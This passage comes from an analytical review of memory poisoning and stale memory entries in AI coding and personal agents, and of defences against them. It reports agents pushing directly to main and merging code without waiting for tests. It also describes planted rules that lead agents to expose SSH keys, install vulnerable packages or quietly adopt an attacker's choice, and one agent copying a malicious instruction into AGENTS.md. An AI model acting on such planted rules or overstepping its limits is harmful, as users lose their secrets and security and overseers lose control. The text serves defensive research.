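| GPT-5.4, at the user's request | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, on a schedule | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, at the user's request | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5, on a schedule | 92.9% | 94.6% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
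| Sonnet 4.5, at the user's request | 92.9% | 80.4% | 89.3% | 71.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer of the false memories than the other two models, especially when the user had asked it to check the inbox. But an agent that resists every simple attack can still be vulnerable to a better one, so testing only simple attacks can overstate its safety.

The figures assume that the email has already reached the inbox. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a spam filter would have stopped it. They also used a language model, not real users, to judge whether the agent's reply would have revealed the attack.

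In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that much plainer attacks often got malicious rules into agents' memory. They tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 192 of their 288 cases, the malicious rule was in outside content such as an imported document. In the other 96, it came as an instruction from a collaborator with few privileges. Over three rounds, the agents stored 1,920 of the 2,304 rules from outside content (83%).

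This result doesn't contradict the failed attempts in *Bad Memory*, because the user's task in *MemHarmBench* asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the researchers prompted the agent a second time if it stored nothing. The situation is realistic, since a developer might make a similar request about a document she hasn't read closely. But the 83% doesn't apply to an agent that only comes across a malicious rule while summarising a document. In separate experiments with no second prompt, agents stored between 15% and 60% of the rules, depending on the rule, the agent and how well the rule fitted the task.

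The number of stored rules was also identical in all three rounds for each combination of agent and model. Independent runs would normally vary a little, so the three rounds probably provide less evidence than the total suggests.

### How long a planted entry stays

Ordinary work removes few planted entries. Wang, Feng and colleagues had Claude Code read a malicious rule, then gave it up to four sessions of unrelated work without asking it to correct or delete anything. With GPT-5, the agent stored the rule in 60 of 120 cases. The rule was still there in 56 cases after two sessions and 52 after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number fell from 48 to 44 and then to 40. A developer could get through four sessions in a day, so the test can't show whether entries last for months.

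Gadgil and colleagues looked at whether an agent removes a planted entry after working with it in view. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted three kinds of entry:

- A coding rule told the agent to add code to new Python files that would expose the engineer's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines.
- A note on project preferences told it to install an old version of a package with known security holes.
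- A general rule told it to recommend a particular credit card.

In each sequence, the agent did a task related to the entry, then an unrelated task, then another related one. The table shows how often the entry was still in memory at the end of ten trials.

| Model | Key rule | Package note | Credit card rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
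| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it left almost all of the entries in place. In one reply, it warned the user that the credit card rule looked like an attack, said it would ignore the rule, and asked whether to delete it. Asking is arguably right, because an agent that deletes instructions whenever it is suspicious will sometimes delete legitimate ones. But until the user agrees to delete it, the entry remains a risk to anyone who switches to a weaker model, for instance because they have nearly used up their allowance on the stronger one.

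The two OpenAI models usually deleted the key rule and replaced it with a rule against exposing secrets. However, the workspace files included instructions for agents to maintain their own memory and edit it freely. Agents without such instructions might delete less.

In the package note test, GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, so its action rate was zero. But it didn't recognise the instruction as malicious. It told the user to carry out the installation and copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, moving it from a file that the agent might not open to one that it always reads. Neither the survival rate nor the action rate captures this behaviour well.

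### What agents do with a planted entry

An agent's response depends heavily on how suspicious the planted instruction looks. This table shows the action rates from *Bad Memory* when the agent did a single task with the entry already in its files, again over ten trials:

| Model | Exposed the private key | Installed the vulnerable package | Recommended the credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
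| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger model from each company refused to expose the key, an obviously harmful action. Installing a package looks like routine preparation, and Opus 4.7 did it in nine of ten trials. In the other trial, it identified known vulnerabilities in that version, refused to install it and used a safer function instead. It could therefore recognize a reason to reject the instruction, but usually didn't. Developers have ordinary reasons for the certificate preference, as they do for installing a package, so the preference is more like the package than the key.

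Each rate comes from only ten trials, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 94%. The columns also aren't directly comparable, because each entry was in a different file. The file with the key rule loads automatically, but the agent had to decide to open the other two.

The repeated sessions show how code can reinforce a planted entry. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten trials in the first related session and in all ten in the second. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the agent wrote the harmful lines into a file in the first session and was less suspicious when it later found them in existing code. It exposed the key in an average of 1.6 of the two sessions, compared with 0.6 if it had followed the rule only in the first. The stored rule alone would account for part of this difference. The rise from six to ten could also be chance, because Haiku 4.5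 had exposed the key in eight trials of the single-task test, which was the same as the first session.

Harm can continue after the action rate falls. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 installed the vulnerable package in eight of ten trials in the first session but only one of ten in the second. The researchers attribute Haiku 4.5's drop to the package already being installed, so the engineer was still exposed to its security holes.

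When the researchers combined two planted entries, the order mattered. Opus 4.7 installed the package in seven of ten trials when that attack came first, but in none when the attack on the private key came first. GPT-5.5 installed it in five trials in the first order and none in the second. An obvious attack may have made both models less likely to follow other instructions, although Haiku 4.5 still installed the package every time after the key attack.

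*MemHarmBench* tests a different kind of action, which is writing something for the user, such as an expense summary, a safety guide or a maintenance plan. The researchers checked whether the agent's text contained the attacker's choice. In one case, an agent had read a malicious note about expenses in an earlier session. It later wrote a complete and tidy summary that named the wrong company as the recipient of a payment.

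When the agents had stored a rule from outside content, they followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks. To get the share of all attempts that succeeded, one has to multiply this by the entry rate. For OpenClaw with GPT-5, this gives

$$\frac{480}{576} \times \frac{360}{480} = 0.833 \times 0.75 = 0.625.$$

The corresponding figures for the other three combinations are between 49% and 57%. With either model, Claude Code stored more of the malicious rules than OpenClaw but followed a smaller share of those it stored. Comparing the agents on only one of these rates would therefore be misleading about which is safer.

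Agents that followed a malicious rule usually did the rest of the job properly. In 56% of the cases with a stored rule, averaged over the four combinations, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and did nothing unusual. The rate was 83% for rules that changed a protected setting in a maintenance plan. A reviewer who looked only for missing work or strange behaviour would have approved those plans. The test ended with the written plan, though, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have applied the setting or whether another safeguard would have caught it.

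The main experiment had no comparison group without a malicious rule, but a smaller experiment using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 did. The agent viewed a web page, then ranked three options by score in a new session. It put the attacker's option first in 2.5% of cases after viewing a clean page, 42.5% after a page with the malicious instruction in text, and 40% after a page with the instruction in an image. The attacker's option had the lowest score, so the agent had little reason to rank it first other than the instruction.

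Agents also applied some rules outside their stated scope, as in the certificate example. Wang, Feng and colleagues labelled a malicious rule as applying either to the record in the task or to a different one. Claude Code with GPT-5 followed the rule in 45% of cases when the label matched the record in the task and in 25% when it didn't. This suggests that a note saying "test server only" might reduce the damage from the certificate preference but wouldn't always prevent it.

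The email study has the highest action rates, partly because the researchers tested only false memories that had already worked. They inserted each of 200 false memories directly into the memory of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept the 108 that led to the intended bad behaviour. In the main test with that agent, a stored entry affected later behaviour in about nine cases out of ten, but the rate for unselected false memories would be lower. Entries about cybersecurity had less effect than those about health, money or other subjects, even though the agents stored them just as readily. Zhang and colleagues think the models' safety training sometimes stopped them from acting on dangerous security advice. None of the agents was writing code, so the result doesn't show whether they would have resisted an insecure coding preference.

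A user's chance of noticing the attack also depended on what the user asked. When the researchers added a request for the agent to say what it had checked and done, the share of attacks that met all three conditions fell from 75% to 1.8% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 48.2% to 23.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Most of the improvement with GPT-5.4 came from more revealing replies. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the entry affected its later behaviour in 48.2%. The request therefore helps only if the user reads the answer and removes the entry.

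The researchers recommend controls that don't depend on the user asking. Zhang and colleagues want agents to record where each entry came from and to get the user's confirmation before making sensitive changes to memory. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Such a review would have given the engineer a chance to stop GPT-5.2 from moving the package instruction into AGENTS.md.

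## Reports from coding agents in everyday use

In the attack tests, researchers knew which entry was wrong because they had written it. In everyday use, someone has to notice a bad result and then trace it to something in memory, and few public reports do both. Studies give better evidence of how often project memory files disagree with the code, but they mostly don't show what agents did as a result.

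### Claude Code's own notes

Users have complained that Claude Code relied on MEMORY.md, the index of its own notes, without checking it against the current code. The complaints concern versions 2.1.139 to 2.1.141, which are from mid-May according to Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). A guide from the vendor Aident, *Claude Code Auto Memory Stale or Too Large?*, cites reports on the issue tracker that incomplete summaries in that file led to bad answers. Aident warns that such reports don't prove that memory caused every wrong answer. They are weak evidence of harm, since a user can see a wrong answer and an outdated note without knowing whether one caused the other.

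The timestamps that Anthropic had added to notes in version 2.1.75 wouldn't be enough to prevent such answers. A timestamp doesn't show whether the code has changed since the agent wrote the note, and an incomplete summary can be misleading as soon as the agent writes it.

Memoir's *The 5-second answer that was wrong* shows in more detail how an agent can check a note and still get the answer wrong. The author staged the case in Apache Sedona, an open-source library for processing map data. To match two large datasets by location, Sedona first divides the space into partitions. Nearest-neighbour searches need one specific partitioning scheme, while other kinds of match use the scheme in the user's settings. The author told Claude Code that the project standard was always to use the nearest-neighbour scheme, and had the agent save this rule.

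In a new session, the author asked which scheme to use for a match of the other kind. With the saved rule, Claude Code recommended the wrong one after five seconds. It had searched the code for the scheme's name, found it in the nearest-neighbour file, and taken that as confirmation. Without the rule, it spent 103 seconds reading several source files and gave the right answer, including the warning that the other scheme was only for nearest-neighbour searches.

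Nobody shipped the advice, so it did no harm. The post compares answers to the same question with and without the entry, which makes the cause clearer than in the user complaints, but it describes only one run of each. The question also asked the agent to refer to any project rules, which made it more likely to use the bad one. And Memoir sells a memory product as a remedy for this problem.

A memory can also be harmful when everything in it is accurate. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), a practitioner's note, describes an agent that started every session by reading its status file, which had grown into a log of its own corrections. According to the note, each recorded correction made the agent more hesitant the next time, and its user kept objecting to this. If so, the agent reinforced a pattern by recording it, much as in error reproduction. This is an interpretation of the behaviour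 of one agent, which might have been hesitant anyway.

### The same bug without a bad entry

An error can also keep coming back when memory contains nothing wrong. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes using Claude Code to build an app that was supposed to mark concerts as live at their start time. The code was written for dates in one format, but the database driver returned them in another. The feature failed every minute for 24 hours before Meiklejohn noticed during a concert.

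The next day, Claude wrote a companion feature with the same bug and removed the previous night's fix in the same commit. The next repair missed part of the code, so concerts again failed to go live for two days. Meiklejohn counts this as the bug's fourth appearance. He says it happened because nobody had tested the code against a real database, and he mentions no stored note that recommended the faulty pattern.

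He had added correct rules to CLAUDE.md after such failures, and the file had grown to more than 500 lines, but he says that the agent kept ignoring its lessons. The file's length may have contributed, because Anthropic says that Claude follows instructions more consistently when they are specific and concise. But his examples include a missing lesson as well as an ignored one. In one session, Claude merged code without waiting for the tests and pushed another change straight to the main branch. It had never saved a lesson from an earlier incident where the same thing went wrong. He also writes that the agent saved a note against pushing to main and then pushed to main in the same session, which would be a case of ignoring a lesson.

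Meiklejohn counts no mistakes that memory prevented. But he was unlikely to notice a prevented mistake, so the count is weak evidence about whether the notes ever helped.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

The best-known incident involves a wiki, a shared document store, rather than the agent's own notes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, viewing their account information or seeing prices.

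Amazon says that none of the recent incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, what the wiki page said or what the engineer did, so nobody outside the company can attribute the six-hour failure to the wiki.

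Accounts of the wider cause conflict. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second left them out. In its public statement, Amazon says the cause of the one incident was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's own account of the bad advice, unless "cause" means only the failure to contain the damage.

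Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of AI, which makes its admission about the wiki fairly credible. The incident supports one part of the argument about stale entries, namely that an agent can present an old document as current advice and an experienced person may act on it. Amazon describes one engineer following the advice in one incident, so the case doesn't show amplification. The company says it has since updated its internal guidance.

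### How often project memory files are wrong

Project memory files are easier to study because many are public and their history is in version control. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 3,602 of them from 3,346 open-source projects. The files made 41,090 claims about where files and folders were. A program couldn't find 5.3% of these paths, but when the researchers reviewed a sample of the missing ones, only 42% were real errors. The rest included examples, generated files and paths outside the repository. That gives an estimated error rate of

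$$0.053 \times 0.42 \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2%, similar to the 3.5% they estimated for README files, which people write for other people.

Slightly more than half of the real errors were claims that had been wrong from the start, and the rest had gone out of date. Of the claims that were correct when written, 2.6% went out of date while the researchers followed them, a period that was typically less than two months. Developers or their agents fixed 61% of these, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The ones they missed had been out of date for a median of 59 days when the study ended. About a quarter of the files had visible signs of an agent's involvement in their first commit, and the raw share of missing paths was about the same in these files as in the rest.

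In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) report that 23.0% of 356 repositories had at least one stale reference to code, though only 1.27% of the individual references were stale. They searched for names, such as those of functions, libraries and scripts, that were in the code when someone first committed the file mentioning them but had since disappeared. One CLAUDE.md file still named a function that had apparently been removed in a rewrite of the user interface. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the references flagged as stale and found that 32 were genuine. The method also misses references that someone added to a file later, so the true share of repositories could be higher or lower.

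*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives examples of the same problem in two large projects. After Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days and included an instruction to skip the newer patterns. In the repository for OpenAI's Codex, an AGENTS.md file included an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed. Maintainers corrected both files. The paper doesn't report any damage from agents following the outdated instructions.

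In the same paper's laboratory runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match a stale file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A team would probably notice these failures quickly. It would be less likely to notice a problem in the other 60 runs, in which Codex usually followed the file when writing new code and didn't mention the conflict.

Studies differ widely on how often teams update the files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. Ghimire and Damian put that share at 38%. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67.0% of Claude Code's files had changed in multiple commits. These studies cover different projects and kinds of file, and new files have had little time to change. These figures also don't measure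 error, because an unedited file can still be correct.

### Rules the code already breaks

Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable than paths. Ghimire and Damian turned 184 such rules into automatic checks and confirmed by hand that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. In a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold, they found five violations the checks had missed, so the true share is probably higher. This table shows three of the broken rules and the number of imports that violated each.

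| Rule, shortened | When written | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it | 132 | 74 |
| Do not import `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| No dependencies on legacy `pkg/og/` (being phased out) | 21 | 21 |

The first and third describe the code the team wants, so it would be misleading to call them errors. An agent that follows them in new code is doing what the team asked. The second does not include the fact that the existing code does something else. An agent might take the 107 examples as the real convention and ignore the rule, or it might start rewriting working code. Teams could avoid some of this confusion by writing down which existing code is exempt.

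Agents rarely broke the rules in practice. Among 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule, the researchers confirmed a new violation in 5 of the 1,728 with traces of an agent and 9 of the other 5,752. The rate was 1.8 times as high for agents, but with only 14 violations this could easily be chance. The comparison covers only sound rules, so it does not measure how often agents obey bad ones.

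None of these studies counted guidance that discourages safe practice. Ghimire and Damian cite earlier work on 2,303 such files, which rarely covered security. So in a typical project, the file would probably neither contradict nor encourage the certificate preference.

### Security problems in agents' pull requests

Agents also leave security problems in real repositories for reasons that may be unrelated to memory. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala examined 4,022 pull requests by agents such as Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They looked only at lines added to sensitive files, such as build configurations, shell scripts and files that may hold secrets. Two language models searched these lines for patterns that suggest a security risk, and at least one flagged something in 38.9% of the pull requests.

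This rate counts warning signs, not proven vulnerabilities. Of the 8,701 patterns, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, such as installing a package without fixing its version, which could allow a later, compromised release to be installed. The category covering disabled TLS, unencrypted connections and weak ciphers had 96 cases, or about 1.1%. The certificate preference would mostly affect application code, which the study didn't search, so this figure can't show how common such errors are there.

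People caused many of the most serious problems. The researchers found 74 real secrets, such as working passwords or access keys, in the agents' pull requests and attributed 67.6% of them to humans. Reviewers or security tools flagged only 14 of the 74. Reviewers who miss a working password may well also miss a familiar-looking insecure setting such as `verify=False`.

Sakib and colleagues don't attribute any of these problems to memory. That would require knowing what each agent had stored and retrieved, which pull requests don't normally record. The 38.9% figure is therefore useful only as background. Security problems are common enough in agents' work that finding one in an agent's code and a bad note in its memory doesn't show that the two are connected.

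### Why the cause is hard to establish

Public reports are a selective sample because people write about failures they noticed, and vendors write about failures they say their products fix. Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code proves that bad notes can produce insecure advice, but Cisco staged the failure. If a stored error blends in with the surrounding code, as expected from the concealment argument, people may never report it. Counting reports could therefore greatly underestimate the damage from unnoticed errors and overestimate how often memory causes the errors people do notice.

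Even a careful user may be unable to reconstruct what happened. The relevant note may have changed, the session transcript may be gone, and a note on disk may not have been in the model's context. Anthropic has far better access than users do, but it still needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of a Claude Code bug that affected stale sessions. The faulty change had passed code reviews and automated tests. That bug didn't involve a wrong memory entry, but a user who saw its effects could easily have blamed one.

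*An Hour Down Claude Code's Memory Hole* is a user's account of an agent that took detours, saved unwanted notes and once edited a file without reading it, guessing wrongly at its contents. The user says the agent improved as soon as auto memory was off. They blame the feature's built-in instructions, which they say took up about 47% of the system prompt, and not any particular note. Turning the feature off removes both the instructions and the notes, so the improvement can't show which was responsible. The before-and-after comparison was also informal, and the later tasks may have been easier.

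Controlled comparisons have tested whether real project memory files help coding agents, not how much harm bad ones do. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on three real repositories with and without such files. A file could change what an agent did, but it never turned a nearly correct solution into a passing one. The researchers had rated the files good or excellent, so the result is little evidence about the harm from a bad one.

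## Trials of checks: what to store, what to trust and what to review

Tracing a bad result back to a memory entry is hard, so developers have good reason to check entries before they cause problems. They can check an entry before the agent stores it, while it is in the store, and when the agent retrieves it. If those checks fail, developers can still catch the insecure code. Most of the trials used planted or outdated entries. The certificate preference is neither, because it came from an honest developer and was only ever right for one test server.

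### Before the agent stores an entry

Chen and colleagues tested a safety filter that checks each preference before the assistant stores it. A language model quotes any part of the preference that might lead to insecure code, or answers "No". If the model quotes something, the system blocks the entry and tells the user why. GPT-4o caught all 29 risky preferences from the ChatGPT tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 28 from the Gemini tests. The check took an average of 1.5 seconds per entry with GPT-4o and 2.9 seconds with Gemini.

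This perfect score may not carry over to everyday use. The researchers tested no harmless preferences, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored just as well, and developers would soon turn such a filter off. Every entry also used the fixed sentence described earlier and named an insecure pattern outright. An agent's own abstraction might be much vaguer, for example that new clients should follow the existing ones. The filter could not detect the risk in that without information about what the existing clients do. Even for entries just like the tested ones, catching all 29 is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

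Subtler entries are harder to catch. *MemPoison* (2026) tested defences against planted entries at three levels of difficulty. Without a defence, the entries steered agents to the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. With a method that sanitises memory, the rate was 8% at the easiest level and 37% at the hardest. With a filter that looks for unusual entries, the rates were 41% and 54%. The certificate preference would probably get past such a filter, because it looks like any other preference about how to write requests.

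Such filters can at least be fast. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports that its anomaly detector takes about two milliseconds per new entry. It checks each entry once, whereas a check at retrieval has to run again for every task.

A developer can try to counteract a bad preference without blocking it. Chen and colleagues left the insecure preference in memory and added the request "Please consider potential security risks and write the implementation securely", either at the end of the prompt or as another memory entry. They used Python tasks for which the assistant had written vulnerable code only when the preference was stored. The table shows the average vulnerability rate and average pass rate on functional tests.

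| Condition | ChatGPT: vulnerable | ChatGPT: passes | Gemini: vulnerable | Gemini: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure preference only | 53.4% | 77.8% | 53.8% | 75.4% |
| Request added to the prompt | 29.0% | 61.9% | 20.2% | 69.4% |
| Request stored in memory | 21.8% | 65.5% | 34.1% | 76.6% |
| Preference blocked by the filter | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 76.2% |

The request lowered the vulnerability rate by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but a substantial share of the code was still vulnerable. Putting the request in the prompt also made ChatGPT's code less likely to work, lowering its pass rate by 15.9 points. In one case, ChatGPT added a list of permitted packages, and some valid tests then failed.

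ChatGPT wrote safer code when the request was in memory, and Gemini did so when it was in the prompt, but each had fewer than 30 tasks, so this difference could be due to chance. Some of ChatGPT's percentages fit 28 tasks rather than the stated 29. The zeros for the filter result from the choice of tasks, because both assistants had written secure code for all of them without the preference.

### Deleting and replacing entries

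Xiong and colleagues tested three rules for deleting records, using the same three agents as in their experiments on storing. Periodic deletion removes records that the agent rarely uses. If $\text{freq}_t(i)$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$ by time $t$, and $t'$ is an earlier time, the rule deletes the record when this expression equals 1:

$$\phi_{\text{period}}(i) = \mathbb{1}\left[\text{freq}_t(i) - \text{freq}_{t'}(i) \le \alpha\right]$$

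So a record has to earn more than $\alpha$ retrievals in each period to stay.

History-based deletion looks at how well the agent did when it had the record in front of it. Once the agent has retrieved a record more than $n$ times, the rule deletes it if

$$\frac{1}{\text{freq}_t(i)}\sum_{m=1}^{\text{freq}_t(i)} \Phi(q_m, e_m) \le \beta.$$

Here $\Phi$ is an evaluator's score for the agent's work $e_m$ on task $q_m$, the $m$-th task for which it retrieved the record. If the agent has retrieved a record for six tasks and solved two of them, the average score is one third, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the record.

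Combined deletion uses both tests. The next table shows accuracy or success rates, with the final number of records in brackets. The evaluator was either a language model or a comparison with the known correct answer.

| Evaluator and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, no deletion | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| LLM, periodic | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
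| LLM, history-based | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| LLM, combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Correct answers, periodic | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Correct answers, history-based | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Correct answers, combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |

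Deleting examples based on their past usefulness helped when the evaluator was reliable. The intrusion agent's accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67%, a gain just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the LLM evaluator, the same rule cut the agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. Xiong and colleagues explain that the LLM sometimes misjudged the agent's work, so the rule removed good examples. Periodic deletion, which needs no evaluator, shrank the store by at least 60% in every case and never changed performance by more than 1.5 percentage points.

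The paper's formula for combined deletion seems to be wrong. It multiplies the two tests, $\phi_{\text{period}} \times \phi_{\text{history}}$, so a record would have to fail both before the rule deleted it. That should leave more records than either rule alone. In all six comparisons, however, combined deletion left fewer. The reported sizes fit a rule that deletes a record if it fails either test:

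$$1 - (1-\phi_{\text{period}})(1-\phi_{\text{history}})$$

The gains may have come from deleting unhelpful records as well as wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records often held tasks similar to the current one, but the agent's output differed from the stored output. They conclude that these records were poor examples for the agent to follow, though a correct record can also be a poor example.

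The obvious evaluator for a coding agent is the project's test suite. The certificate preference would score well, because clients that skip verification pass ordinary tests. Periodic deletion would probably not remove the preference either, because the agent would retrieve it whenever it wrote an HTTP client. Both rules might, however, delete a sound security note that the agent rarely needed.

A stale entry needs to be deleted and replaced. According to *PROJECTMEM*, when a new fact reaches Mem0, a model chooses between storing it as a fresh entry, revising an old entry and removing one. In Zep, a stored fact becomes invalid once a model judges that later information conflicts with it. Both systems depend on the model recognising that two entries concern the same thing.

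*StaleBench* (2026) tests this step. In one example, a system stores that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for one team, later stores that he rides for another, and is then asked which team he rides for now. Two matching methods put the same statement first for all 468 questions and differed only in the other entries they passed to the model. When the entries had no visible dates, the model's accuracy with the two methods differed by 65.6 percentage points. So ranking the right entry first isn't enough if the model also receives outdated ones.

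### Recording where an entry came from

A provenance record makes it possible to find everything a bad entry has influenced. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), for example, each memory has four provenance fields: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, that agent's trust level at the time, and a history of changes. To remove everything derived from an entry, the system also needs a record of which earlier items each new item drew on.

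*Forget the Lineage* (2026) gives an exact definition. Each item $o$ has a set of ancestors $\text{Anc}(o)$. For a set of unwanted items $\Phi$ (unrelated to the evaluator above), the lineage closure is

$$Cl(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : \text{Anc}(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\},$$

which contains the unwanted items and everything derived from them, directly or not. In the paper's example, Alice tells her agent a new door code on Monday. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a note that she has a new code, and on Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. Deleting the code properly means dealing with all four items.

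In the certificate example, let $p$ be the preference, $e$ the record of the session in which the agent wrote the payment client, and $r$ the rule it then drew about service clients. If the system recorded the links, $Cl(\{p\}) = \{p, e, r\}$. The payment client is in the repository, not the memory store, so someone would have to find and fix it separately.

This closure can be too large. The weekly profile may contain a lot of correct information unrelated to the door code. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a repair procedure that withdraws all the descendants, then restores only those that pass validation. According to the survey, this depends on links that many systems no longer have, because they condensed old records into summaries without keeping track of the sources. *MemLineage* (2026) records weighted links to an entry's parents because an agent's summary of planted text can look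 just like a summary of harmless text, and a later filter can't then tell them apart by their wording.

Attack tests suggest that the descendants of poisoned records, such as skills an agent learned from them, are a practical problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, cites a study called SkillJack, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill persisted after the original poisoned records were gone.

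*memorywire* (2026) compared seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. Its score combines the removal of bad entries ($ER$), the retention of useful ones ($UR$) and resistance to the bad ones coming back ($RR$):

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

Doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64, and removed four of the five classes of planted entry, including those that had passed through another source. A procedure based on OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, which scans the text for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, scored only 0.036. The best-scoring procedure uses a provenance field in the paper's own memory format, so an independent replication would be useful.

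Deleting entries by source wouldn't remove the certificate preference, because it came from the developer. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) similarly assigns trust by source, treating statements from the user as trusted but not web pages, tool output or other agents' entries. The paper stresses that these labels record only how an entry arrived, and that a trusted entry may still be wrong. In this case, knowing an entry's source helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

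Tracing an agent's output to its source could also help people notice errors. *LMLineage* (2026) demonstrates a tool that links each sentence of the output to the text it came from. After an agent ran a destructive command, one click led from the output to the poisoned web text behind it. A demonstration can't show how often such traces would be right, but this kind of tool might have settled some of the disputed reports from everyday use.

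### Rechecking an entry before use

GitHub checks the facts Copilot stores about a repository when an agent is about to use them, because resolving conflicts in advance would be expensive at its scale. For example, one stored fact is that the API version must match in three files, with a citation to the line in each. GitHub prompts a later agent to open those lines before applying the rule, and encourages it to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the fact or the lines no longer exist. GitHub found that these few reads added no significant delay.

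GitHub tested the system by adding false facts to repositories. These facts contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that the agents caught the contradictions and corrected the facts in every test case, but doesn't say how many cases there were. The result is encouraging for catching stale entries and crude forgeries, but not for catching entries that accurately cite insecure code.

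GitHub also ran an experiment with real developers, who merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For Copilot's code review, 77% of the feedback on comments was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub describes both differences as highly statistically significant. In a separate test, memory raised the precision of code review by 3% and its recall by 4%, although GitHub had deliberately overrepresented memories from abandoned branches.

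These results are good evidence that developers found the system useful. They don't show how much the rechecking contributed, because nobody had memory without it. The merge rate also doesn't measure security, and it could even rise if memory makes insecure code look more like the rest of the repository.

A citation can also be too broad. In the *EA-Graph* experiments on ported code, a change to the original code cast doubt on about 17 of 96 earlier checks, but comparing whole files flagged about 88. EA-Graph instead stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each value or piece of logic that a claim depends on. If a table lists separate rates for ordinary customers and VIPs, changing the VIP rate doesn't cast doubt on a claim that used only the ordinary rate. If the new content is missing, the system marks the claim as unprovable so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

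Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the old claims better with these records than with prose notes in all seven test projects. The result for Claude Sonnet 5 was inconclusive because it often got a perfect score without the records. The wording of the task also mattered. In an earlier round that asked a vague question about which behaviours the change affected, agents with the fingerprints did no better than agents without them.

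An agent could also look up the conversation that an entry came from. For the certificate preference, this would be the debugging session in which the developer mentioned the test server. But agents often don't check the source. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents were given six one-line memories and could open the source records of two before making a business decision. One memory was a ban on reusing a particular discount, but a newer record had withdrawn it. The agents opened the record behind that memory about one time in five, and in 116 of 150 episodes their decision followed the outdated ban.

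The six models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, usually used the correction once they received it. When Nakayashiki reserved one of the two checks for that record, the number of decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models improved similarly.

This fix requires knowing in advance which memory is wrong, so Nakayashiki also tested remedies that don't:

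- One sentence told the agents to give priority to memories that state a limit on an action they are considering. It raised the share of decisions that fitted the current record by 89.3 percentage points.
- Displaying the date of the newest source record had no clear effect on which records the agents opened.
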